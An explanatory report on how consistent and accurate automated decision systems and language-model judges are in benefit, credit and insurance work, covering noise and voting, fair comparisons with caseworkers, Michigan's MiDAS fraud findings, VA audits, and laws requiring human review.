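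Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, which raised the flip rate, so the 86% reflects order effects as well as random variation. The answers were also deliberately close in quality, which raised the rate further, whereas many routine claims are clear-cut. At temperature zero, the share of departing verdicts fell from about 14% for both models to 2.8% for one and 7.9% for the other.

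Newer models vary as well. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models compare 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers, then ran 500 of the comparisons two more times. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on every repeated pair, while GPT-6 Luna did so on 81%. But Flash-Lite's verdict changed on 14% of the 4,000 pairs when the two answers swapped places, an inconsistency that repeating the same comparisons would not have revealed.

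*Decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of a written answer, look steadier. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), four of the five decision models tested made the same decisions when given the same 50 items twice. However, 50 matching pairs can't rule out a flip rate as high as about 6%, or 600 of 10,000 monthly claims. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a decision model changed its verdict at least once in five runs on 2.9% of one set of items, all of which had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A language model in the same paper gave consistent verdicts on only 71 of 82 items.

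Rewording a prompt can change a model's answers more than repeating it does. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 880 items through 25 models, twice with each of two wordings. Beyond the variation between repeats, rewording reduced agreement by between 3.4 points, when models chose the more relevant of two passages, and 18.1 points, when they rated a summary from one to five. Merging the five ratings into high and low cut the larger figure to 7.4 points, so much of the loss came from having more categories to move between. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same company, the researchers could establish an effect above 2 points, their minimum for practical importance, on only two of the four tasks. One small Llama model gave identical summary ratings every time the prompt was repeated but changed a third of them when the wording changed.

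The software around a model also affects its consistency. Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement with itself on the summaries fell from 99.8% to 68.4% when it ran inside a program that fed it items in batches of fifty. An office should therefore test the model inside the software that will handle its claims.

Errors in a claimant's writing can push decisions in one direction. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, had four models read 3,822 short passages about two people and decide whether each passage supported a stereotyped claim about one of them or about neither. The researchers then added typos and slang or removed punctuation. At a realistic level of such errors, between 0.7% and 12.3% of verdicts changed, depending on the model and the type of error. Changes from "neither" to one of the people outnumbered the reverse by up to 120 to 1, although both kinds of verdict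 were common on the clean text. The errors had therefore produced a bias that would not cancel out over many passages. If a benefit system reacted to typos by refusing more claims, people writing in a second language could lose aid they were entitled to. The study did not test benefit claims, but an office can test for this effect by adding typos to its own test files.

*LLM Output Drift* (2025) uses a bank's credit assessments as an example of what an auditor might check. Two small models each repeated their outputs exactly at temperature zero, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent only 12.5% of the time across all tasks and temperatures. Both this paper and the medical device study measure consistency without checking whether the outputs are correct.

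### Voting over repeated runs

An obvious remedy for random variation is to run each case several times and take the majority decision. Suppose the model approves a claim in 90% of runs, so that two runs disagree 18% of the time. A majority of five runs approves if three, four or five of them do:

- exactly three approvals: 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 7.3%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 32.8%
- all five: 0.9⁵ = 59.0%

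The total is 99.1%. Two separate majorities of five would disagree only 1.7% of the time, at five times the processing cost.

Voting helps much less on a claim that the model approves in 60% of runs. A majority of five approves that claim 68% of the time, and two such majorities still disagree 43% of the time, compared with 48% for single runs. Yagubyan found the same pattern. A majority of three runs matched the 50-run verdict about 90% of the time on average, but on questions where the answers varied more, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 were too few to reach 95%. Running every claim many times is therefore wasteful. An office could instead run each claim two or three times and give a caseworker the ones where the runs disagree.

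Voting makes the model's most frequent answer more frequent, whether or not that answer is correct. If the household in the 90% example is over the income limit, a majority vote of five raises the chance of a false approval from 90% to 99.1%.

For amounts of money, the error formula from earlier shows what repetition can remove. If the office averages *n* independent runs, then:

mean squared error = bias² + noise² / *n*

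Suppose a model awards $20 too little on average, and its awards vary between runs with a standard deviation of $20. A single run has a mean squared error of 400 + 400 = 800. Averaging five runs reduces this to 400 + 80 = 480, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 404. More runs can't reduce the first 400, because it comes from an error that every run shares, such as a mistake in the instructions they all follow.

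### How many opinions a panel supplies

Using several different models could help more if they make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong on 10% of claims, independently, a majority of them is wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of claims. If they are all wrong on the same claims, the majority is still wrong on 10%.

In practice, models tend to err on the same items. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 models three language tasks of 1,000 items each, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had already labelled each item. When the researchers scored each answer as right or wrong, the 32 models' votes were equivalent to only about two independent votes (1.97 to 2.23, depending on the task).

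A standard formula shows why using many models can add little. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of *r*, the effective number of votes is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With 32 models and a correlation of 0.48, that is 32 / 15.9, or about 2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the effective number above 1 / 0.48, or about 2.1.

The number also depends on the panel's purpose. When the aim was to match how the hundred people had split between the answers, the same models were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.75 independent human labels. Li and colleagues raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points by starting with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replacing one or two of them with models that made different mistakes. But they chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gain on new items could be smaller.

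In the study by Han and Kim, three models from different companies all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the pairs where all three picked a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened on only 3.5%. The reference standard was a single person's vote, so the result doesn't prove that the models shared an error. Three sound models would all disagree with a person who had unusual taste.

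The researchers also combined the votes into 23 comparisons between chatbots, which averages out much of the variation in individual taste. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the human result on 22 of them, and both missed the same one, so checking one model against the other would not have revealed the mismatch.

One plausible reason different models make the same errors is that developers train them on overlapping text. A simpler reason in a benefit office is that every model on the panel gets the same instructions and documents. If the instructions misstate the overtime rule, 32 models may agree on the wrong decision, and their agreement will look like strong evidence that the decision is right.

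### Consistency and accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues propose a fuller test for *agents*, systems in which a language model takes actions such as looking up a booking or issuing a refund. They divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures in all:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, take the same steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness: whether the agent still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the request.
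- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence indicates when it will fail.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks its rules, and how much harm that does.

The overall score excludes safety because an agent that behaved well 99% of the time and caused a disaster in the other 1% could still have a good average.

The study measures outcome consistency on one task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate it is 0.8² = 0.64, which is also 1 minus twice the 18% chance that two runs disagree. The study used five runs per task, which tends to overstate consistency. A task with a true value of 0.64 would score 0.71 on average, because an agent often looks more consistent over a few runs than it is.

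This measure distinguishes between agents with the same accuracy. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of attempts. One always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and fails on the rest, so it scores 1. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so it scores 0.2² = 0.04. An office could learn which cases the first agent gets wrong and send them to caseworkers, but it couldn't do this with the second agent, which is equally likely to fail on any case.

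The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first had 165 tasks that required web research and work with files. The second, which is closer to regulated office work, had 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as handling refunds and cancellations under the airline's policy. Accuracy rose steadily in newer models, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on customer service and hardly at all on research. Outcome consistency remained low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On the customer-service tasks, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

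The customer-service result comes from few tasks because an earlier check had found errors, including wrong reference answers, in 24 of the original 50. The researchers dropped those 24, and measured accuracy went up. When an office tests a system against its own past decisions, some of those decisions may also be wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues hold that today's models need a separate test of consistency, though they accept that a system that is never wrong must also be consistent. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and is right 95% of the time. Two runs could agree on every case, if the same 5% is always wrong, or disagree on up to 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of cases, if every case has the same 5% chance of error on each run. In an office that handles 10,000 claims a month, running the system again could therefore change the decision for anywhere from none to 950 households.

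## Comparing people and machines on the same work

In the first escalation example, the software was right on 97% of its claims and the caseworkers on 85% of theirs, but the software's claims were easier. On the full caseload, the two would have been about equally accurate. To learn which is more accurate, an agency has to give both the same claims.

### A fair test

In the SNAP office, a fair test could go like this:

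1. Draw 1,000 recent claims at random, including refusals.
2. Give a caseworker and the software the same copy of each file, as it stood on the day of the original decision.
3. Have reviewers who belong to neither side settle the correct decision from that copy, without seeing anyone else's answer.
4. Before counting errors, write down how much worse a false denial is than a false approval.
5. Report the results for each type of claim as well as the total.

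The people who wrote the software's rules should not be the reviewers. If they misread the overtime rule when writing the software, they would misread it again when marking the answers, and would mark the software's wrong overtime answers as correct. Managers who trained the caseworkers have the same conflict of interest.

Suppose the test produces these results:

| Type of claim | Claims | Caseworkers' errors | Software's errors |
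|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wages | 700 | 40 | 10 |
| Overtime | 200 | 20 | 40 |
| Self-employed | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 60 |

The software makes 60 errors, of which 45 are false denials and 15 are false approvals. The caseworkers make 80 errors, of which 30 are false denials and 50 are false approvals. If a false denial costs a household $900 and a false approval costs taxpayers $300, the software's errors cost $45,000 and the caseworkers' errors cost $42,000, so the caseworkers do slightly less harm even though they make a third more errors.

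People will dispute those dollar amounts, but managers don't have to agree on them exactly. The software makes 15 more false denials and 35 fewer false approvals, so it does less harm as long as a false denial is less than about 2.3 (35 / 15) times as bad as a false approval. Managers only have to agree on whether the ratio is above or below that.

Dividing the work by claim type might also reduce errors. If caseworkers decided the overtime claims and the software decided the rest, together they would make 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 errors, fewer than either makes alone. The office should confirm this on new claims, because it chose the division after seeing these results.

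Reviewers' time is likely to be the main expense, but they don't have to review every claim to find out whether caseworkers or the software make fewer errors. When the two agree on a yes-or-no claim, both are right or both are wrong, so the claim doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose that, out of 1,000 claims, both get the same 20 wrong, the caseworkers alone get another 60 wrong, and the software alone gets another 40 wrong. Reviewing only the 100 disagreements would show that the software made 20 fewer errors. This is fairly weak evidence that the software is more accurate, since a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur about once in 18 tries if the two were equally accurate. The reviewers should also examine a sample of the 900 agreements, because reviewing only disagreements would miss all 20 shared errors.

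Like a noise audit, this test leaves out the phone calls caseworkers would normally make to employers. Only a trial in live service would measure how much those calls help.

### Past decisions as the answer key

Scoring software against caseworkers' past decisions can understate its accuracy. An office may do this instead of using reviewers because it already has thousands of old decisions. On the 1,000 claims above, the caseworkers would be 100% accurate by definition. The software would score 90% because it disagrees with them on 100 claims, although its true accuracy is 94%. On 60 of those 100 claims, the software was right and the caseworker was wrong, but the office would count them as software errors.

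For yes-or-no decisions, the number of apparent errors follows a simple formula:

apparent errors = software's errors + caseworkers' errors − 2 × errors they share

In this example, the software has 60 + 80 − 2 × 20 = 100 apparent errors. Perfect software would have 80 apparent errors and score 92%. Software that repeated all 80 of the caseworkers' errors and made no others would score 100%. A developer who adjusts the software to raise this score will train it to repeat the caseworkers' errors.

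Auditors can sometimes check decisions against facts that neither the people nor the machines produced. In *Fastställande av SGI* (2026), the Swedish National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen) compared people's actual incomes with the income figure used to determine their sickness and parental benefits. Sweden's social insurance agency makes about 9 million decisions a year on this figure, with some steps automated. The figure generally matched actual income when people had supplied new income details. But about 7.5 million of the decisions reuse an earlier figure after limited checks, and accuracy falls clearly as that figure gets older. The result is often too low, partly because people confirm their old details even after their income has changed.

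Scoring those 7.5 million decisions against past decisions would have hidden the problem, because an outdated figure would match the past decision it came from. Actual income is also an imperfect standard, because the law defines the figure as a forecast. A decision can be reasonable when made and still differ from what the person later earns.

A reference standard must also be recent. DWP measures error in five or six benefits each year and typically carries forward the last result for the others, according to the NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. If DWP automated a benefit between two measurements, the published error rate would still be the old process's.

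### Refused applicants

A lender has a harder problem, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose staff approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of the 600 defaulted. New software would have approved 500 of the same 600 people, plus 100 whom the staff refused. Of the 500, 40 defaulted. Nobody knows how many of the other 100 would have defaulted, because they never had a loan.

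The software's approvals could therefore have led to between 40 and 140 defaults. The software does better than the staff only if fewer than 20 of the 100 unknown applicants would have defaulted. The lender could estimate that number from how often similar people who got loans defaulted. But staff may have refused the 100 for reasons that aren't in the file, such as an evasive answer about a job, in which case they would be more likely to default than those similar borrowers.

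If the law allows it and the lender can afford the losses, the lender can approve some of these applicants at random and count how many default. If it lent to 50 of the 100 and six defaulted, the best estimate would be 12 defaults among the 100, and 52 in total for the software. That would put the software ahead of the staff, though not by much for such a small sample.

Benefit claims are easier to check because reviewers can investigate whether a household qualified last month even if the office refused its claim.

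### A fault that makes every decision wrong

Even a perfect test on 1,000 files measures the software only on a day when it is working. In a hypothetical office that makes 100,000 decisions a year, caseworkers err independently on 5% of them. The software errs on 1% in a normal year, but each year there is a one-in-100 chance of a fault that makes every decision wrong.

| | Caseworkers | Software |
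|---|---|---|
| Errors in a normal year | about 5,000 | about 1,000 |
| Errors in a year with the fault | – | 100,000 |
| Average errors per year | 5,000 | 1,990 |
| Standard deviation | about 69 | about 9,850 |

The caseworkers' standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 69, so their total hardly changes from year to year. The software's average is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,990. Its total has a 99% chance of being about 1,000 and a 1% chance of being about 100,000, which gives a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99) × 99,000 ≈ 9,850.

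A household should prefer the software because its chance of a wrong decision is 2% instead of 5%, and it makes little difference to that household how many others are wrong. An agency has more reason to worry about the year when the fault occurs. If its appeals staff can correct 10,000 decisions a year, they could correct all of the caseworkers' errors but would need ten years to correct those caused by the fault. The average number of errors is a poor guide when harm grows faster than the number of errors. If harm grew with the square of the yearly total, the software would do about four times as much harm as the caseworkers on average.

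The software makes fewer errors on average as long as the yearly chance of a fault is below about 4%. At that rate, the 99,000 extra errors from a fault average out to about 4,000 a year, which cancels the software's advantage of 4,000 fewer errors in a normal year. An office can't learn the chance of a fault from its own experience, because even at 4% a year it would have a two-in-three chance of going ten years without one.

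In May 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General reported in *VBA's Special Monthly Compensation Calculator in the Veterans Benefits Management System* that the department's claims software had a faulty calculator, whose errors could leave veterans underpaid. The International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA* describes another way software can become faulty, which is that the law changes and the system doesn't. In August 2025, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman published an investigation of one such case, in which automatic decisions cancelled people's income support without considering their circumstances.

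Quick detection affects this comparison more than anything else. If the office finds the fault after a month and repairs it at once, the bad year has about 9,250 errors instead of 100,000. The software's average falls to about 1,080 errors and its standard deviation to about 820. An agency that samples decisions every month, can reverse the wrong ones and keeps enough trained staff to take over should prefer the software. If a fault would take years to notice, or if errors cause harm that no refund can repair, such as a missed cancer, the caseworkers may be the better choice because their errors stay steady at 5,000.

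This comparison favours the caseworkers because it assumes that their errors are independent. If the errors had a correlation of just 0.01, perhaps because everyone attended the same training course, the standard deviation would rise from 69 to about 2,180. One person can also cause thousands of errors, as the VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) shows. VA regarded senior benefits representatives as the last line of defence against errors in claims.

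### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had a shared fault of this kind for almost two years. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud by people who had received unemployment benefits. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees.

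Employers reported wages for a whole quarter, but eligibility depended on what a person earned in each week of a claim, so under one rule the agency averaged the quarter's wages over its weeks. Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. The employer reports $7,800, which averages $600 a week over 13 weeks. The worker truthfully reports no wages for the last seven weeks but appears to have hidden $600 in each of them. A consulting company had recommended averaging for cases where the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible earnings information.

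When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. It classified anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, as having committed deliberate fraud. It did the same to claimants who gave certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also denied giving false information on purpose. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no means of judging. It then issued the notices, which allowed 30 days to appeal. If the claimant did not appeal, MiDAS demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, and it could take tax refunds and wages to collect the debt.

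Many people learned of the accusation too late to appeal. In the case study *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl, a law professor who had represented claimants, describes decisions sent to old addresses years after people had stopped claiming benefits. Even a timely protest did not always prevent collection. Grant Bauserman, whose lawsuit led to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested in time. The agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been eligible and had not misled anyone, and it later returned his money.

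The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions around August 2015, after staff warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the court later cited testimony from an official, Stephen Geskey, that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". In November 2015 the US Department of Labor formally found that the automatic decisions violated federal regulations.

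The agency then reviewed its old fraud findings. By late 2016 it had examined 22,427 fully automated ones and reversed 93%, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). It next reviewed cases that the computer had flagged but in which staff had some involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's May 2017 update, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), reported 6,872 reversals in 14,454 cases, or 47.5%. The agency published the final count that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

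| | Computer alone | Computer flag, then staff |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier counts | 22,427 reviewed, 93% reversed | 14,454 reviewed, 47.5% reversed |
| Final count, August 2017 | 40,195 reviewed, 85% reversed | 22,589 reviewed, 44% reversed |

In total, the agency reversed about 44,100 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. These totals leave out 4,955 cases that claimants had already taken through appeals. Kohl applies the 93% rate to all 60,000-plus findings, but the final count does not support that. If the first 22,427 cases are all among the 40,195, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the remaining automated findings, a lower rate than in the first batch.

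The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

### Why 85% and 44% are not a fair comparison

The final error rate was roughly half as high when a person was involved, but this does not show that the person caused the difference. The agency did not send cases to investigators at random, and the investigators had more information. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the second group as having both staff involvement and contact with the claimant.

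Differences between the cases could explain the whole gap in reversal rates. Suppose reviewers reverse 95% of findings that rest on quarterly wages alone and 20% of findings with weekly wage records, whoever made the decision. If 87% of the computer's cases and 32% of the investigators' cases had only quarterly wages, the reversal rate would be 85% for the computer and 44% for the investigators, even if the investigators had improved nothing.

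It can be uncertain whether a person or a machine made a decision. In the *Cahoo* case, an agency witness attributed one claimant's fraud findings to a human examiner, but the computer record labeled changes "batch", meaning an automatic step. Those changes took a few seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The reversals are also an imperfect count of errors. The agency was reviewing its own decisions, and it sometimes had evidence that the original decider lacked. In the May 2017 figures, 15% of reversals followed new information from a claimant, and another 7.5% relied on information that had arrived after the decision. The Department of Labor had also since disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often would not do. Some reversals therefore reflect missing evidence rather than proof of innocence.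 For most reversals in the final count, the agency says the person had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The review covered only findings of fraud, so it could not show how much real fraud either group had missed.

The figures establish that the automated findings were unacceptable, even without a comparison with staff. About 34,000 of 40,195 accusations were reversed, which means that the agency could not defend most of them, even after allowing for changed rules and late evidence.

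Involving a person does not remove an error if the person follows the same faulty rule as the machine. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the 6,872 reversals in the staff group, or about 4,950 cases. Those cases make up 34 percentage points of the group's 47.5% reversal rate, and all other reasons make up the remaining 13. The court found that staff could decide cases with the same logic trees as MiDAS. An investigator who applied the averaging rule would have reached the same wrong finding as the computer.

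### Software and staff at Veterans Affairs

The closest recent audit evidence comes from VA, whose inspectors examined automated decisions and staff decisions separately in 2026. The automated decisions were about payments to survivors of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. The software reads scanned documents and applies fixed rules to them. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* found deficiencies in at least 8,000 decisions or letters, such as incomplete summaries of the evidence and incorrect formatting. At least 2% of decisions had legal errors, which led to an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments.

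In its full report, the VA Office of Inspector General (2026) estimates that the system made 8,100 automated decisions in the period, so nearly all of them had some defect. But it also says the available evidence supported granting the benefit in most of them. The headline of WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) mixes up these two findings. A claim isn't ruined when a family receives the right benefit with a badly worded letter, although the family has a legitimate complaint, particularly if it later needs to appeal.

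The VA Office of Inspector General (2026) examined cases from 2024 in which VA proposed or decided to reduce a veteran's disability payments. It estimated that staff had made at least one error in about 9,300 of 27,100 cases, or 34%. Some of these errors were procedural, such as giving too little notice, and others could change what a veteran received, such as using the wrong effective date.

The inspectors' 34% for VA's staff is not comparable with either software figure, because reducing a disability payment is a different task from granting a survivor's benefit, and the 34% combines kinds of error that the software report separates. Staff look much better or much worse than the software depending on which software figure is used. For a sound comparison, the inspectors would have to apply one checklist to both staff and software decisions and count wrong outcomes separately from defective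 paperwork.

VA's quality checks could not fairly compare software with staff, because they were less rigorous for automated death claims than for claims that staff handled. If software and staff made the same number of errors, the weaker checks would find fewer of the software's errors and make it look more accurate. The inspectors recommended the same scrutiny for both. Their review also did not establish how accurately the software denies claims. Task & Purpose reports that the inspectors found no wrongful automated denials, but they said the overpayments might be a sign that the system was also rejecting valid claims.

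VA disability claims provide another source of evidence, in which software and staff assess the same file. Rating software applies VA's rules and proposes a result, which the staff member deciding the claim can override. In May 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General (2026) called overrides critical to accurate decisions but recommended improvements to how VA manages them. According to FedScoop, a dozen overrides had led to more than $67,000 in wrongful payments and medical costs.

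Twelve costly overrides do not prove that staff should stop overriding the software, because other overrides may have corrected its errors. VA could test whether overriding helps by giving reviewers a random sample of overridden claims, with the software's proposal and the staff member's decision unlabeled and in random order. If the reviewers sided with the staff on 140 of 200 claims and with the software on 60, overriding would have prevented 80 more errors than it caused in that sample. VA would also need to sample claims where staff accepted the software's proposal, to find the software errors that staff missed.

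## Finding out which decisions the law leaves to a machine

Before an agency chooses an escalation threshold, it has to find out which decisions the law lets software make. In the SNAP example, software decided 8,000 of 10,000 monthly claims alone. But federal law requires states to use merit-system staff (employees hired under civil-service rules) to certify SNAP households, which assumes that a person does the certifying. However accurate its software was, a state would have to agree with USDA on how much it could automate.

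Even a partial legal limit on the software reduces coverage and raises costs. Suppose that 5,600 of the software's 8,000 decisions are approvals and 2,400 are refusals, and that the law lets software approve a claim but requires a caseworker to refuse one. Caseworkers must then decide those 2,400 claims as well as the 2,000 below the threshold, or 4,400 in all. Coverage falls from 80% to 56%, and the monthly cost rises from $70,000 to $142,000. Lowering the threshold would let the software approve more claims, but caseworkers would still have to make every refusal.

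Laws on automated decisions make four main demands, and one law can make several of them:

- A person must make the decision.
- A person must be available if the applicant asks for one.
- A person must be able to intervene in the system's work.
- The organisation must give reasons and keep records.

The first demand limits how high coverage can go. The others usually allow higher coverage but add duties, and each depends on an assumption about what the person will do.

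### Decisions that a person must make

Arizona has a rule of this kind for health insurance. Insurers often require *prior authorization*, or approval before a treatment. They may deny it, or deny a claim afterwards, because they judge the treatment not medically necessary. Arizona State Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

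*Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026), by the Arizona Medical Association, the doctors' group behind the bill, describes it as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker. The enacted text never mentions AI. An earlier House version from the Arizona State Legislature began with an express ban on using AI to deny claims, but the final bill put a duty on the medical director instead. The final wording is broader because it also covers recommendations from fixed rules, a nurse or an outside contractor. But it is also looser, because a director may use an AI recommendation as long as they don't rely on it alone. The text does not specify how much else they must read.

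Before the new law, a licensed medical director had to sign each prior authorization denial on medical grounds and explain it in writing, according to the Arizona State Legislature's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The new law adds the individual review and the independent judgment, and requires both for denials of claims for treatment already given as well. It doesn't cover denials on other grounds, such as a lapsed policy, and it doesn't limit automatic approvals.

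Other US rules have a similar core requirement. Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the federal Medicare programme, must have a physician or another suitable health professional review a medical-necessity denial before issuing it. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The ban on delay could matter a great deal where software decides which requests wait for a clinician.

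All these rules assume that the clinician forms their own view. In *Physicians Warn of AI-driven Medical Claim Denials, Urge Legislators to Act* (2025), the Arizona doctors' group argued that physicians can make nuanced clinical judgments about each patient. Such judgments take time, but Arizona's law sets no minimum time for a review. A director who signs 400 denials in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each.

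### A person on request

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

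An organisation can't always avoid Article 22 by adding an employee at the end of the process. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The UK's old version of Article 22 was very similar, according to the law firm Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, says the change moves the law from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" and does not apply retroactively. Software may now make many significant decisions alone if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, get human intervention and contest it.

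Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted. They need either explicit consent or a combination of grounds, such as legal authorisation and a substantial public interest. A UK benefit office could therefore automate a decision based on pay slips more easily than one based on a medical report.

Under the new UK rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so its legal category depends on how well the reviewer does the job. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, warns against token review and expects a competent person to examine the decision properly and in good time. Suppose a UK office handled 10,000 claims and escalated 2,000 of them to caseworkers. If the caseworkers signed whatever the software proposed, all 10,000 decisions could count as solely automated, and the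 office would owe the safeguards to every claimant, not just the 8,000 whose claims weren't escalated.

The Act does not specify how much work a person must do for their involvement to be meaningful, although ministers can issue regulations on this. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. The Act uses a weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is not entirely automated if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, even if nobody takes that opportunity.

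A right to ask for a person helps only those who learn of the decision and know they can challenge it. Suppose 150 of the 240 wrong decisions in the SNAP example are false denials. If one in ten of those households asks for a person, the other 135 don't get one. Some of Michigan's claimants could not have asked in time because the fraud notices went to old addresses. The reviewer must also be able to reach a different answer, and a caseworker bound by the same faulty overtime instruction can't.

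### A person able to intervene

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include those that assess eligibility for public benefits, rate the creditworthiness of individuals, or assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems that handle claims for burst pipes are not on the Act's list. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

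The Act separately requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 does not generally require anyone to review each decision. One employee who monitors 8,000 automated decisions a month and can override any of them or stop the system might be enough.

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In the meantime, a European lender still has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

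The AI Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, so a European system like Michigan's MiDAS would probably fall outside Article 14. Article 22 of the GDPR and the UK rules cover automated processing of any kind. An office that checks only the AI Act could therefore miss the law that applies to its oldest software.

Article 14 relies on an overseer recognising when to intervene. The overseer can stop the system, but confident refusals like those in the overtime example give no sign that anything is wrong.

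### Software that may approve but not deny

Many health insurers let software approve a request but allow only a clinician to deny it, so no patient loses care through a software error alone. This arrangement also fits laws like Arizona's, as long as the clinician really reviews the case.

In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer says that AI does not determine whether care is approved or denied. The insurers Cigna and Aetna also say they never use AI to deny claims or care. Stacie Sutter, a vice president at Ensemble Health Partners, accepts that this is technically true but objects that the software determines "which cases enter the denial risk pathway". It approves the straightforward requests and sends the rest to a clinician, and only those sent to a clinician can be denied. Sutter's firm handles billing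 for hospitals and doctors, who lose money when insurers deny claims, but her point doesn't depend on her motives.

For example, suppose that 10,000 requests all deserve approval and that clinicians wrongly deny 5% of the requests they see, whoever submits them. The software sends more requests from small clinics to review, perhaps because their paperwork is less complete.

| | Small clinics | Large hospitals |
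|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Sent to a clinician | 1,000 (50%) | 1,600 (20%) |
| Wrongly denied | 50 | 80 |
| Share of requests wrongly denied | 2.5% | 1% |

Patients of small clinics are two and a half times as likely to be wrongly denied care, even though the software denies no requests and the clinicians treat both groups alike. If the insurer doubled the share of requests it sent to review, wrongful denials would double from 130 to 260. Sutter says she isn't accusing the physicians of bias, and the disparity in this example arises without it. The effect would be larger if clinicians also denied requests more readily because the software had flagged them.

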